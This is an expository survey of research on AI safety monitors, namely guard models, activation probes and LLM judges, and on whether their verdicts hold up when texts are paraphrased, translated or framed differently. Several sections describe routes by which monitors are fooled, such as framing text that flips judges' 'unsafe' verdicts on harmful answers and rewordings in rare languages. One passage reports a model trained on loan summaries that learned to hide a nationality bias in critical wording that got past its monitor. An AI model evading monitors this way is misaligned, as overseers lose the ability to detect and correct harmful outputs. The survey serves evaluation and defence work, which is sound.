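# Intent and phrasing in AI monitoring: what survives when a text is reworded

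## What style, content and intent mean, and why a monitor can confuse them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Gemini, responds to text with text. Companies that offer these models often also run a monitor, which reads the model's inputs, outputs or internal computations and flags what looks harmful or deceptive. The operator wants the flags to depend on what a user or model is trying to do, but the monitor has to infer this from wording alone. People can word the same request in many ways and use the same sentence for opposite purposes, so a monitor may be responding to phrasing when its operator believes it is responding to intent.

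Researchers in stylometry, the quantitative study of writing style, mostly try to work out who wrote a disputed text, so they need to separate the writer's habits from the subject matter. People who build monitors need the same separation, but they want to keep the subject matter and purpose and discard the habits. Nobody has found a clean way to separate what a text says from how it says it.

### How the monitors work

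Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. A text monitor is a separate language model that reads the monitored model's input and output. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's internal numbers as input.

A guard model is a language model that scores texts as safe or unsafe. It has two jobs, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls prompt moderation (is the user's request unsafe?) and response moderation (is the answer unsafe, given the request?). Meta's Llama Guard, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes it, returns the label "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories of harm involved. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy written in ordinary language. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), it converts the relative likelihood of "Yes" and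 "No" as its next word into a probability that the text breaks the policy, with a decision cutoff of 0.5. It gives no reasons, so users can't tell from the score which features of the text produced it.

Probes start further inside. As a language model processes a text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, describe the simplest version. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$, the probe computes

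$$p=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j+b\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. In use, the system intervenes whenever $p$ exceeds a chosen threshold. The appeal is cost. The monitored model has already computed its activations, whereas running a comparably capable language model over every conversation could double the bill.

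Neither design receives the aim as an input. *ExpGuard* lists "detecting malicious intent in user queries" among the tasks of WildGuard, another guard model, but WildGuard receives the query, not the intent behind it. Training rewards the use of whatever in the text predicts the label, which may be a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. *Safety Reconstructed* suggests that guard models may use shortcuts because their training concentrates on one verdict word, which encourages them to rely on a handful of discriminating features. Relying on such cues is a problem in cybersecurity, where, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts look very much like common and valuable defensive ones.

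### Content and style

Content usually means what a text conveys, and style means how it conveys it. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, use this distinction to define style transfer, the automatic rewriting of a text in another style. In their example, "Please, let us know of your needs" becomes "What do you want?" Both sentences ask for the same information, but most people would rather receive the first, which suggests that style and content are hard to separate.

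More exactly, a paraphrase is a rewording meant to preserve content, and content is whatever a good paraphrase preserves. Style consists of the choices of words, constructions and punctuation that can vary while the content stays the same. The definitions of paraphrase and content are circular, since a good paraphrase is one that keeps the content, so researchers ask people whether two texts mean the same. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), a framework for testing whether a model captures style, treats the two as hard to separate and controls for content with parallel sets of paraphrases. Anyone who reports that a monitor reversed its verdict on a paraphrase should therefore give some evidence that the paraphrase preserved the content.

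At a minimum, a monitor should be able to distinguish a question about how to kill a Python process from one about how to kill a person. The questions share a verb and a grammatical structure and differ only in content, since the first is about stopping a computer program. XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, collects questions like the first. A monitor that flags both is reacting to the word "kill", and we can call that an error without a theory of intent.

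In other cases, style is harder to separate from content. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two ways a change of style can affect content. Rewriting a specialist's sentence for lay readers may keep the meaning but lose detail. Rewriting a negative review as a positive one, which the field long treated as a change of style, keeps most of the detail but changes the meaning. *A Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Perspective for Understanding Style in Text* (2019) goes further and argues that style "plays an active role in bringing about meaning", with examples in which one wording is vague and the other definite. *Textual Stylistic Variation* (2022) describes stylistic variation both as the difference between "two ways of saying the same thing" and as an integral part of what the writer communicates.

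That last position seems right. Politeness, hedging and technical vocabulary can each change what a careful reader takes from a text, even though they are easy to classify as style. This is a frequent problem for restyling systems. Troiano and colleagues report that systems that preserve meaning mostly make only small stylistic changes, and that bold changes tend to make the text less readable.

### Habit, attribute, idiolect, register

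"Style" has a second ambiguity, which has caused confusion between research fields. In authorship research, it means a writer's habits, the choices they make repeatedly across texts. In style transfer, it means an attribute that a writer can switch on or off, such as formality or politeness. Wang (2026) warns in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* that reliably telling formal from informal prose does not show that a system can identify authors, or vice versa. For monitoring, habits are relevant to provenance (who or what produced a text), while attributes are relevant to how easily a writer could make the same content look different.

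Linguists also dispute what the habits are. On the traditional view, each person has an idiolect, their own version of the language. Nini, a linguist who works on authorship identification, treats this as a basic premise of the field but admits that the field has lacked an adequate theory of how or why idiolects exist. The evidence for the premise is thinner than its popularity suggests. Wang quotes the forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard, who asserted that every native speaker has an idiolect but conceded that nobody had begun to speculate about how much data it would take to characterise one.

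Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, accepts that stylometry works but explains it differently. Sociolinguists who study dialect compare forms with the same meaning, such as "trunk" and "boot", or "swam" and "swimmed". Stylometrists count how often a writer uses "the", "it" or "of" per thousand words, and "the" has no alternative with the same meaning. Theories of dialect therefore cannot explain why such counts distinguish people, but theories of register can. Register is variation that comes with the communicative situation, including its audience, medium, topic and purpose. On Grieve's account, two people in the same situation still choose slightly different registers. For example, one may be a little more narrative and the other more conversational.

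To test this, Grieve took 130 opinion columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, more than 280,000 words in all. Both wrote for the *Daily Telegraph* from the same conservative standpoint, and they have similar social backgrounds. A stylometric analysis and a standard register analysis each separated the two writers along nearly the same dimension. This result is suggestive, but it covers only two writers in one genre, and overlap between the methods does not rule out a personal component, which Grieve does not deny. Wang does not take a side, but says it would help to follow the same writers from one register to another and see which differences persist.

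Whether stylometry measures register or idiolect matters for concealment as well as for theory. People adopt a register to suit a purpose, so if stylometry measures register, style carries some information about purpose, and a writer can also change it by writing as if for another occasion. An idiolect would be harder to change and would reveal less about the writer's aims. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) explicitly takes the register view, treating register variation as "a proxy for communicative intent". This inference is reasonable for writers who are not hiding anything.

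### Intent and deception

Intent is the aim a text serves, and neither its content nor its style need state it. Deception is the case that monitors care about most. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, build their definition on the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom communication is behaviour with the deliberate goal of causing certain thoughts in someone else. A deceives B if there is some proposition P such that

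- A believes that P is false, and
- A attempts to make B believe that P is true.

The definition does not mention truth, so an honest mistake is not deception, even though it is false. An attempt to deceive counts as deception whether or not B believes it.

The definition covers both explicit deception, where P is part of what the words mean, and implicit deception, where A relies on B to infer P from the words and the context. In an example from Gröndahl and Asokan, Bob asks where Jim is. Alice saw Jim in the cafeteria and also saw him leave, but she answers only that she saw him in the cafeteria. Her answer is true, and so is every faithful paraphrase of it, but its purpose is to send Bob to the wrong place. A monitor that checked claims against the facts would pass it. To catch the deception, the monitor would also need to know that Alice had seen Jim leave.

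Gröndahl and Asokan sort deceptive texts by what the deception concerns:

- Literal content: the text says something its author believes false, such as a claim to have stayed at a hotel the reviewer never visited.
- Authority: the author implies a standing that is missing. "This hotel is excellent" from someone who has never been there makes no false claim about a visit but suggests one.
- Intention: the author hides the motive for writing at all. A troll may sincerely believe a statement and post it to provoke a quarrel.

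The boundaries are loose, and their survey puts fake reviews under authority in one place and under intention in another. The troll is still a useful limiting case, because someone else could post the same words in good faith. Nothing in the sentence itself is deceptive; the false P is something like "I am here to discuss this".

Security questions raise the same difficulty even without a false belief. A network administrator and an intruder may both ask how to scan a network for open entry points, in the same words, and want the same answer. Alfano and colleagues sort security tasks into three groups. They count purely defensive tasks, such as writing patches, as always harmless and purely offensive ones, such as stealing credentials, as always harmful. Tasks in the third group, such as network scanning and penetration testing, are harmful only if the purpose is. When three cybersecurity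 specialists sorted requests for *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), they had to discuss the borderline ones, because the answer often depended on missing details about authorization and operations rather than on a mechanical rule. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses this ambiguity in its method, giving participants the same query with either a benign or a malicious motive attached.

A model can pick up a sender's aim when the surrounding text supplies it. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote 120 messages in which a person shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The messages in each pair had identical final lines, but an earlier clause showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. A probe on the activations of a small open model was tested on phrasings absent from its training data. It told the two aims apart with accuracy 0.74 at an early layer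 and 1.00 at a deeper one, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, about chance. When the context merely implied the aim (a birthday present, a portfolio piece), probes on six models still reached 0.87 to 0.95, against 0.65 for word counts.

This is good evidence that probes can pick out more than vocabulary. It is less clear how far this helps a monitor, because Kwon's senders had no reason to mislead and their aim was clear from the context. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, has a related limitation. It uses 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, to test whether models respond to intent or merely to topic and wording. But the prompts show intent through their framing, and an intruder can frame a request as an administrator would.

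### What intent can mean for a language model

Monitors also watch for deception by the model itself, and it is not obvious what counts as a model's aim. An older tradition in AI, summarised in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines intention as "choice with commitment". The agent chooses a goal, looks for ways to reach it and tracks its own success. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) objects that such frameworks usually leave intention unanalysed and fit poorly with systems that learn from data. It proposes a causal test instead, under which an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome.

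Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Write $\pi$ for what the agent does, $\hat\pi$ for an alternative, $U$ for the agent's payoff and $U_{Y_\pi}$ for the payoff when outcome $Y$ is held at the value it would have under $\pi$. In simplified form, the agent intends $Y$ only if some alternative satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

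Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4, so arson yields 6. If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would yield 10, more than arson does, so Bob intends the payout. If only the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would yield 0, which is less than 6, so the car's destruction is a side effect. The full definition handles several outcomes at once and requires the set to be as small as possible, to exclude side effects.

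Nobody can directly observe a language model's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always responds optimally to changes in its world and switches behaviour only when the switch is strictly better. They then tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. When told of a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged the user to call for help. It recommended the aspirin when told that an ambulance was already on its way, so by this test it had intended the user to get help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it kept trying after the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana".

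The test worked less well on a translation request. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, in English, that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The extra sentence may have made the subject recognisable, or it may have shifted the balance from being helpful towards being harmless. In either case, the test changed the wording of the request, and its verdict about intent resulted from the model's sensitivity to that change. The test also relies on the distinction between content and style when judging the answer, because it counts only a change in the answer's meaning as a change of behaviour.

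Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can yet label such cases with confidence. Their concern is strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This excludes a stick insect, which fools predators without trying to. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring some nationalities and penalising explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the bias or learned the wording as a reflex, and Smith and colleagues guess it was a reflex. Role-play makes labelling harder still, because a model playing a guard who lies may be writing fiction. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs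 from its actions by assuming drives such as feeding and fleeing, but this is harder with language models because their goals are uncertain as well as their beliefs.

Experiments therefore measure substitutes for intent. Guard models learn to classify whether a request or answer is harmful under a policy. Some deception detectors target known falsehood, where a model states what it believes to be untrue. These detectors miss Alice, though Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, which might force her to lie outright. Many probes are trained on pairs in which a model produces the same statement under an honest and a deceptive instruction. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) calls such pairs the standard training data for detecting deception. The labels record whether the instruction was deceptive, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that these probes do not consistently rank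 responses by actual lying. In a control where the responses stated nothing that could be true or false, the probes still distinguished the instructions, so a high score on this data may measure how well a probe detects instructions.

### The argument to be tested

Confidence in monitors often rests on a line of reasoning that nobody spells out:

1. A monitor responds only to content.
2. Paraphrase preserves content.
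3. Content settles intent.

If all of this holds, a monitor gives the same verdict on every paraphrase. If it also reads the content correctly, it catches bad intent however the writer phrases it. The claims about monitors and paraphrase are enough to make verdicts stable, but catching intent also requires the last claim. For example, a monitor that answered "safe" to everything would give stable verdicts but miss all bad intent.

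If a monitor responded only to content, its verdict would stay the same when a text was reworded without changing the meaning. The label flip rate tests this by measuring the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase reverses the verdict. False alarms on harmless sentences with frightening verbs would also be evidence that a monitor responds to more than content. Uppaal and colleagues report that models' answers to ambiguous requests change easily under small rewordings. This gives some reason to suspect that monitors' verdicts do too, but the study tested assistants, not monitors.

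The claim that a paraphrase preserves content is partly true by definition, since a rewording that loses content is not a good paraphrase. Whether people and models actually produce good paraphrases is an empirical question, and the claim that they do would be refuted if human judges found that details, certainty or meaning had shifted. The two claims have to be tested together, because someone defending a monitor after a flipped verdict can always say that the paraphrase changed the content. Something other than the monitor therefore has to check whether the content stayed the same.

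Content does not always settle intent, because two texts can have the same content and different aims. The network question is one such pair, and the troll's post and its sincere counterpart are another. Content together with context may still indicate intent often enough to be useful. Kwon's probes support this weaker claim for people who are not hiding anything. For people or models that are hiding something, the claim would fail if monitors with the whole context still could not separate matched requests better than chance. If hidden aims affect style but not content, a monitor built to ignore style would discard evidence it needs.

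## Whether guard models give the same verdict on a paraphrase

Guard models are the easiest monitors to test with paraphrases, because many are free to download and return a score for any text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six and found that all six often reversed their verdicts when answers they had confidently scored as unsafe were paraphrased. About a year later, a larger study reworded users' requests instead and found that most guards' verdicts barely changed. The two results are compatible because the studies reworded different texts and counted flips differently.

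### Six guards and their paraphrases

The six models are two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion). A guard that moderates answers usually receives the user's request too, but it is instructed to judge only the answer. Pinneri and Louizos therefore reworded the answers.

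The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small open language model, wrote the answers and rephrased each one several times, under an instruction to preserve meaning and tone. It then checked its own paraphrases and discarded any it did not rate as equivalent. Each guard scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cutoff of 0.5. An answer counted towards the label flip rate if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of the cutoff from the original.

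Pinneri and Louizos report the flip rate separately for three bins of initial score. Among answers that a guard first scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), between 36% and 75% flipped, depending on the guard. Among ambiguous answers, which scored between the two confident bins, 24% to 83% flipped. Among answers first scored as confidently safe (0.75 or above), fewer than 1% flipped for any guard. The larger Granite Guardian flipped on more of its confidently unsafe answers (60%) than the smaller one did (36%).

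This contrast between the bins doesn't prove that the guards understand safe texts and misunderstand harmful ones. If a guard scores most texts as safe, some of its few very low scores will be accidents of wording, and paraphrases of those texts will tend to score closer to the average. The unsafe bins also look small, since 5 flips in 14 answers would give the rate of 35.71%, and 17 in 32 would give 53.12%. Because the flip rate uses no human labels, a flip from unsafe to safe could be either a missed harmful answer or a corrected false alarm.

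It is also unclear how many of the paraphrases preserved the content. To check Qwen as a judge of this, Pinneri and Louizos ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% were near-equivalent by the human ratings. That share rose above 90% only among the 24 pairs that Qwen accepted with at least 98% confidence. Some of the published examples change the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorized people in, and Llama Guard's score went from 0.21 to 0.90. A guard model might therefore be correct to score the two sentences differently.

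The better evidence is a set of refusals that people wrote and checked by hand. A bare refusal is harmless whatever the user asked for, and Llama Guard 3 8B mostly classified them correctly, with an average safety score of at least 0.95 for each of the 19 rewordings. But 14 of them scored at least 0.79 below the reference refusal after at least one request. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976 but scored 0.99 below the reference in its worst case. These low scores are errors however one defines content, and they depend on the combination of request and phrasing, so a test with only one request could easily miss them.

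### What "at least one flip" measures

The label flip rate depends on how many paraphrases the researchers try. If each paraphrase has a chance $p$ of flipping the verdict, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one flip in $n$ paraphrases is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing a guard's verdict, the chance that at least one of ten changes it is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$. So a guard that gives the same verdict on 95% of paraphrases can have a label flip rate of 40%. A flip rate of 50% over ten paraphrases requires only about a 7% chance that each one changes the verdict.

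In practice the chances aren't independent, because rewording changes the verdict on some texts more easily than on others. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured this for language models' own safety behaviour, not for guards. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one form. Independent failures at the same rates would have given 26% to 58%. The failures therefore overlapped considerably across forms, but the combined rate was still 3 to 13 percentage points above that of the worst single form.

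Adding paraphrases can raise but never lower the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the guard's verdict, so two such shares are comparable only if they use the same number of paraphrases per text. This measure suits worst-case questions, such as what happens when a determined user keeps trying new wordings. The average share of paraphrases that change the verdict is more informative about a guard's ordinary reliability.

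### Training a guard to agree with itself

*When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, an earlier workshop version of the study, contained only the test. The full paper adds a remedy, which is to train the guard, without human labels, to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The most ingenious part of the method is how it chooses that score.

1. The guard scores every paraphrase in a set.
2. A formula converts each score $p$ to log-odds, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
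3. From the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ of the log-odds, a second formula, Bowley's skewness, measures which way the set leans: $B=\frac{Q_3+Q_1-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$.
4. If a few scores are much higher than the rest (right skew), the target $\hat p$ is the 25th percentile. If a few are much lower (left skew), it is the 75th. If the set is roughly symmetric, it is a slightly cautious value such as the 40th.
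5. Training adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance from the target, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|p_i-\hat p|$.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The guard calls three of them unsafe and two safe. Their mean is 0.39 and their median 0.20. In log-odds the scores are about −2.20, −1.73, −1.39, 0.41 and 2.20, so the quartiles are −1.73, −1.39 and 0.41. This gives $B\approx 0.67$, which means the set is right-skewed, and the target is the 25th percentile, 0.15. The scores are on average 0.26 away from the target. Nearly all of that distance comes from the two high scores, which training will pull down.

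The mean, 0.39, would have been a worse target here because two outliers would have pulled three low scores up towards "safe". In the experiments, training towards the mean raised scores so much that some guards scored no answers as confidently unsafe. Flip rates in the ambiguous bin dropped to 14% for the larger guards and 3% for the smaller ones, but accuracy dropped too. Pinneri and Louizos call this robustness "in a trivial sense".

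Their own rule is cautious in only one direction, though. If the example is reversed, so that the scores are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, the target becomes 0.85. If the answer is harmful and the two low scores were correct, the guard is then trained to pass every version of it. Without labels, the method can only strengthen the guard's existing tendency on a set of paraphrases.

The table gives flip rates and accuracy, in percent, before and after training. The unseen styles (Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk) did not appear in training. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers with human safety labels.

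| Guard | Flips, first scored unsafe | Flips, first scored safe | Flips in unseen styles, first scored safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 → 22.2 | 0.25 → 0.56 | 6.5 → 10.0 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 → 7.3 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 13.3 → 17.0 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 → 0.0 | 0.06 → 0.00 | 18.9 → 26.9 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 → 9.0 | 0.77 → 0.44 | 49.4 → 30.3 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
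| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 → 5.3 | 0.58 → 0.28 | 9.7 → 4.0 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 → 3.0 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 11.5 → 10.2 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell steeply, and accuracy rose slightly for every guard except the smaller Granite Guardian. Pinneri and Louizos summarise the gain as a reduction of about 58%. That figure comes mostly from an unweighted average of the three bins, so a few unsafe answers can count as much as a much larger number of safe ones.

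The bins also allow the average flip rate to fall when no verdict has changed. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by the same positive constant. This can't change a value's sign, so no score crosses 0.5 and every verdict stays the same. Yet temperature scaling alone cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 30% to 1%, because it moved answers between bins. With a constant of 5, an answer needs an original score below about 0.004 to stay in the confidently unsafe bin, and the ambiguous bin fills up with stable answers that dilute the flips.

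The paper's appendix avoids this by splitting the answers at the 0.5 cutoff. Among answers first scored unsafe, training reduced flips for all six guards, though by less than the bins suggest (from 59% to 50% for Llama Guard 3 8B, and from 64% to 34% for ShieldGemma 2B). Among answers first scored safe, flips increased for five of the six, including ShieldGemma 2B, which went from 0.8% to 3.6%. If 5 answers in 100 are first scored unsafe, both before and after training, ShieldGemma 2B's total share of flipped answers rises from about 4% to about 5%. So whether training made a guard more consistent overall depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers it scores.

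The claim that the gains transfer to unseen styles is also only partly true. Stability improved in 14 of 18 comparisons, which covered six guards with three bins each. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for every guard, but three guards became less stable on answers first scored safe, and Granite Guardian 8B also got slightly worse in the ambiguous bin. The unusual styles also caused more flips in the untrained guards, where rates that had been below 1% for ordinary paraphrases ranged from 6% to 49%. Some of these rewrites may have changed more than style, since a small model wrote them.

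As a side effect, Pinneri and Louizos's training changed the models' calibration, which is how closely their scores match the observed frequency of safe answers. Calibration improved for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma but worsened for Granite Guardian, which had started out well calibrated.

### Rewording the request and leaving the action alone

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested a different kind of guard under much stricter controls. These guards monitor agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or banking software. Before each tool call, the guard reads the user's request, the agent's steps so far and the proposed action, then allows or blocks the action.

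Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 such steps with existing labels, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks based on 58 user requests. They changed only the request. The agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and the label stayed identical to the last byte, so nobody can attribute a flip to a changed action. They translated each request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and also reworded it in English in six ways:

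- typing errors
- different vocabulary
- a terse version
- a long, polite version
- a casual version
- a paraphrase by a person

Two language models checked that each version asked for the same task, and a person read all the English, German, French and Turkish versions. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so for those translations the team relied on the models' checks and on translating the text back.

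To measure noise, Demirkiran and Ernstberger added a placebo, a version that differed from the original only in its spacing. They also ran guards hosted by outside providers three times on every step. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo and between 12.4% and 14.9% under the six rewordings. Without the placebo, the changes under rewording would have looked like serious sensitivity to wording.

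Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted each guard's placebo rate, averaged over the six rewordings, and found that no general-purpose guard moved by more than 1.4 percentage points. Among four guards built to judge agents, ShieldAgent moved by 3.5 points and AgentDoG by 1.8. The averages hide some effects of tone. The long, polite version reduced false alarms by 4.8 points for one small guard, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, and increased them by 3.0 points for another, Qwen 3.5 9B.

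Translation mattered more, particularly for small guards and less common languages. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess over placebo was 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic. The purpose-built guards were the most sensitive, and ShieldAgent changed 12% of its verdicts in Swahili. After translation, open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless actions, while the only guards that missed significantly more attacks had fewer than 10 billion. Nemotron Nano 9B's attack detection rate was 7.4 points lower in Amharic than in English.

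A few requests accounted for most of these flips. One guard, TS-Guard, blocked 12% of the steps that followed a request to recommend a hotel in Paris when the request was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. The benchmark has only 58 requests, so a few cases like this can shift an average. Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that this probably makes their error margins too narrow.

The team also looked for an explanation after seeing the results. In about 60% of steps, the agent's record restates much of the request in English. Several guards, including TS-Guard and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their verdicts more often on those steps, perhaps because the mismatch between a Turkish request and an English record looked suspicious. Other guards changed their verdicts more often where nothing restated the request, which would fit a general bias against foreign text. Both explanations are plausible,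 but the team had predicted only the second pattern, and many guards showed the opposite.

### Why the two studies differ

The results differ partly because the studies tested different guards. Pinneri and Louizos tested pre-2026 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, while the guards in LinguaGuardBench include large current models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. But newer guards similar in size to the older ones also changed little under English rewording, so age and size can't fully explain the difference.

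A bigger difference is that Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text the guard was judging, whereas Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the request and left the judged action unchanged. The guard in the second study still had all the direct evidence, so one would expect rewording to have a smaller effect there.

Differences in metrics widen the gap between the studies' results. TS-Guard's raw flip rates under the six English rewordings lie between 4.6% and 6.4%, and its placebo rate is 4.5%. If the flips were independent, about 30% of steps would flip under at least one rewording, and 24% would flip under at least one of six harmless edits like the placebo. The same guard's result could therefore be reported as 1.4 points or 30%, depending on the metric. Pinneri and Louizos had no placebo, and they reported separate results for unsafe answers, where flips are most common, while LinguaGuardBench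 averages over all steps.

An older experiment on one of the same guards shows that the result depends heavily on the texts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model restyle 100 answers to harmful requests as bullet points, news or storytelling. Human annotators had labelled half of the original answers unsafe, and a new human annotation of the restyled answers agreed almost perfectly with those labels. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 4% of the unsafe answers before restyling and between 2% and 4% afterwards, a difference of at most one answer. In the paraphrase test, the same guard changed its verdict on half of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe. The unsafe answers in *Know Thy Judge* came from attempts to extract plainly harmful help, whereas the ToxiGen answers included short statements whose offensiveness could depend on a single word. Each answer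 also had few chances to flip, because there was only one rewrite per style.

Other guards did worse on the same texts. In the storytelling style, a classifier from the HarmBench project missed 36% of unsafe answers, up from 12%, and ShieldGemma 9B missed 70%, up from 50%. Human judges saw no change in harmfulness, so the additional misses are the guards' errors.

### Newer judges and reworded answers

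Most tests of newer models on altered answers involve "judges", which are guard models and general chat models that score answers for safety benchmarks. To avoid imperfect paraphrases, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) left the answers unchanged in *Style Over Substance*. They placed a fixed piece of framing text before or after each of 600 answers, half of them harmful and half refusals. Some of the framing only added a tone, such as moralising, and some made a new claim.

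Most of the eight judges changed few of their verdicts, but a few were vulnerable to specific framings. One kind of framing made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and another made Llama Guard 4 change 12.3% of its own. When Llama Guard 4 scored the same framed answer three times, it almost always gave the same verdict, and nearly all of its flips recurred every time. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would therefore not have helped.

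The largest effects came from framing that made a claim. The harmful instructions remained word for word, though such framing arguably changes what the message asserts. Human annotators confirmed 90 of 100 flips as errors by the judge. Framing that affected only tone flipped 2.1% of verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, which is above their noise but much less alarming.

Two comparisons suggest that this weakness is avoidable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard that reasons before it answers, never moved by more than 1.2%, below its own noise rate of 1.5%. A shorter grading prompt with an instruction to ignore tone and framing cut GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had also included an instruction to judge content and not tone, so the exact wording of the instruction evidently matters a great deal.

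There is less evidence on how recent judges handle true paraphrases of answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama model on reworded answers, changed layouts, and longer and shorter versions. The judges handled paraphrase best overall. On most of the benchmarks, they did worse with extra spaces, blank lines and indentation, which left every word intact. The worst result for paraphrase was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% agreement with the expected score on student essays, which had to be graded from one to six. Yes-or-no safety verdicts were steadier. However, these tests used ten texts per benchmark, so one changed verdict moves a result by ten percentage points.

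### When stability comes from not reading

The strongest guard in LinguaGuardBench was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which caught 97.7% of unsafe actions and wrongly flagged 1.2% of safe ones. No translation or rewording changed more than one of its verdicts. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request from its input, all 3,660 of its verdicts on the original wording stayed the same.

So Gemini's stability doesn't show how well it understands a Turkish request, because it did equally well with no request. On this benchmark, the agent's earlier steps contained everything a strong guard needed. Relying on those steps is sensible here, but it would fail when the right verdict depends on the request. Suppose an agent is about to send 500 euros to an unfamiliar account. The payment is fine if the user asked for it, but it is theft if the instruction came from a web page the agent read. A guard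 that ignored the request would give the same verdict in both cases unless the agent's record revealed the difference.

Invariance means that a verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Understanding, in the modest sense a monitor needs, also requires the verdict to change when something relevant does. A guard can be invariant without understanding if it ignores part of its input, as Gemini did, or leans towards one answer, as the guards trained towards the mean did. It can also be consistently wrong. ShieldGemma's accuracy on BeaverTails stayed below 50% after training made it more consistent.

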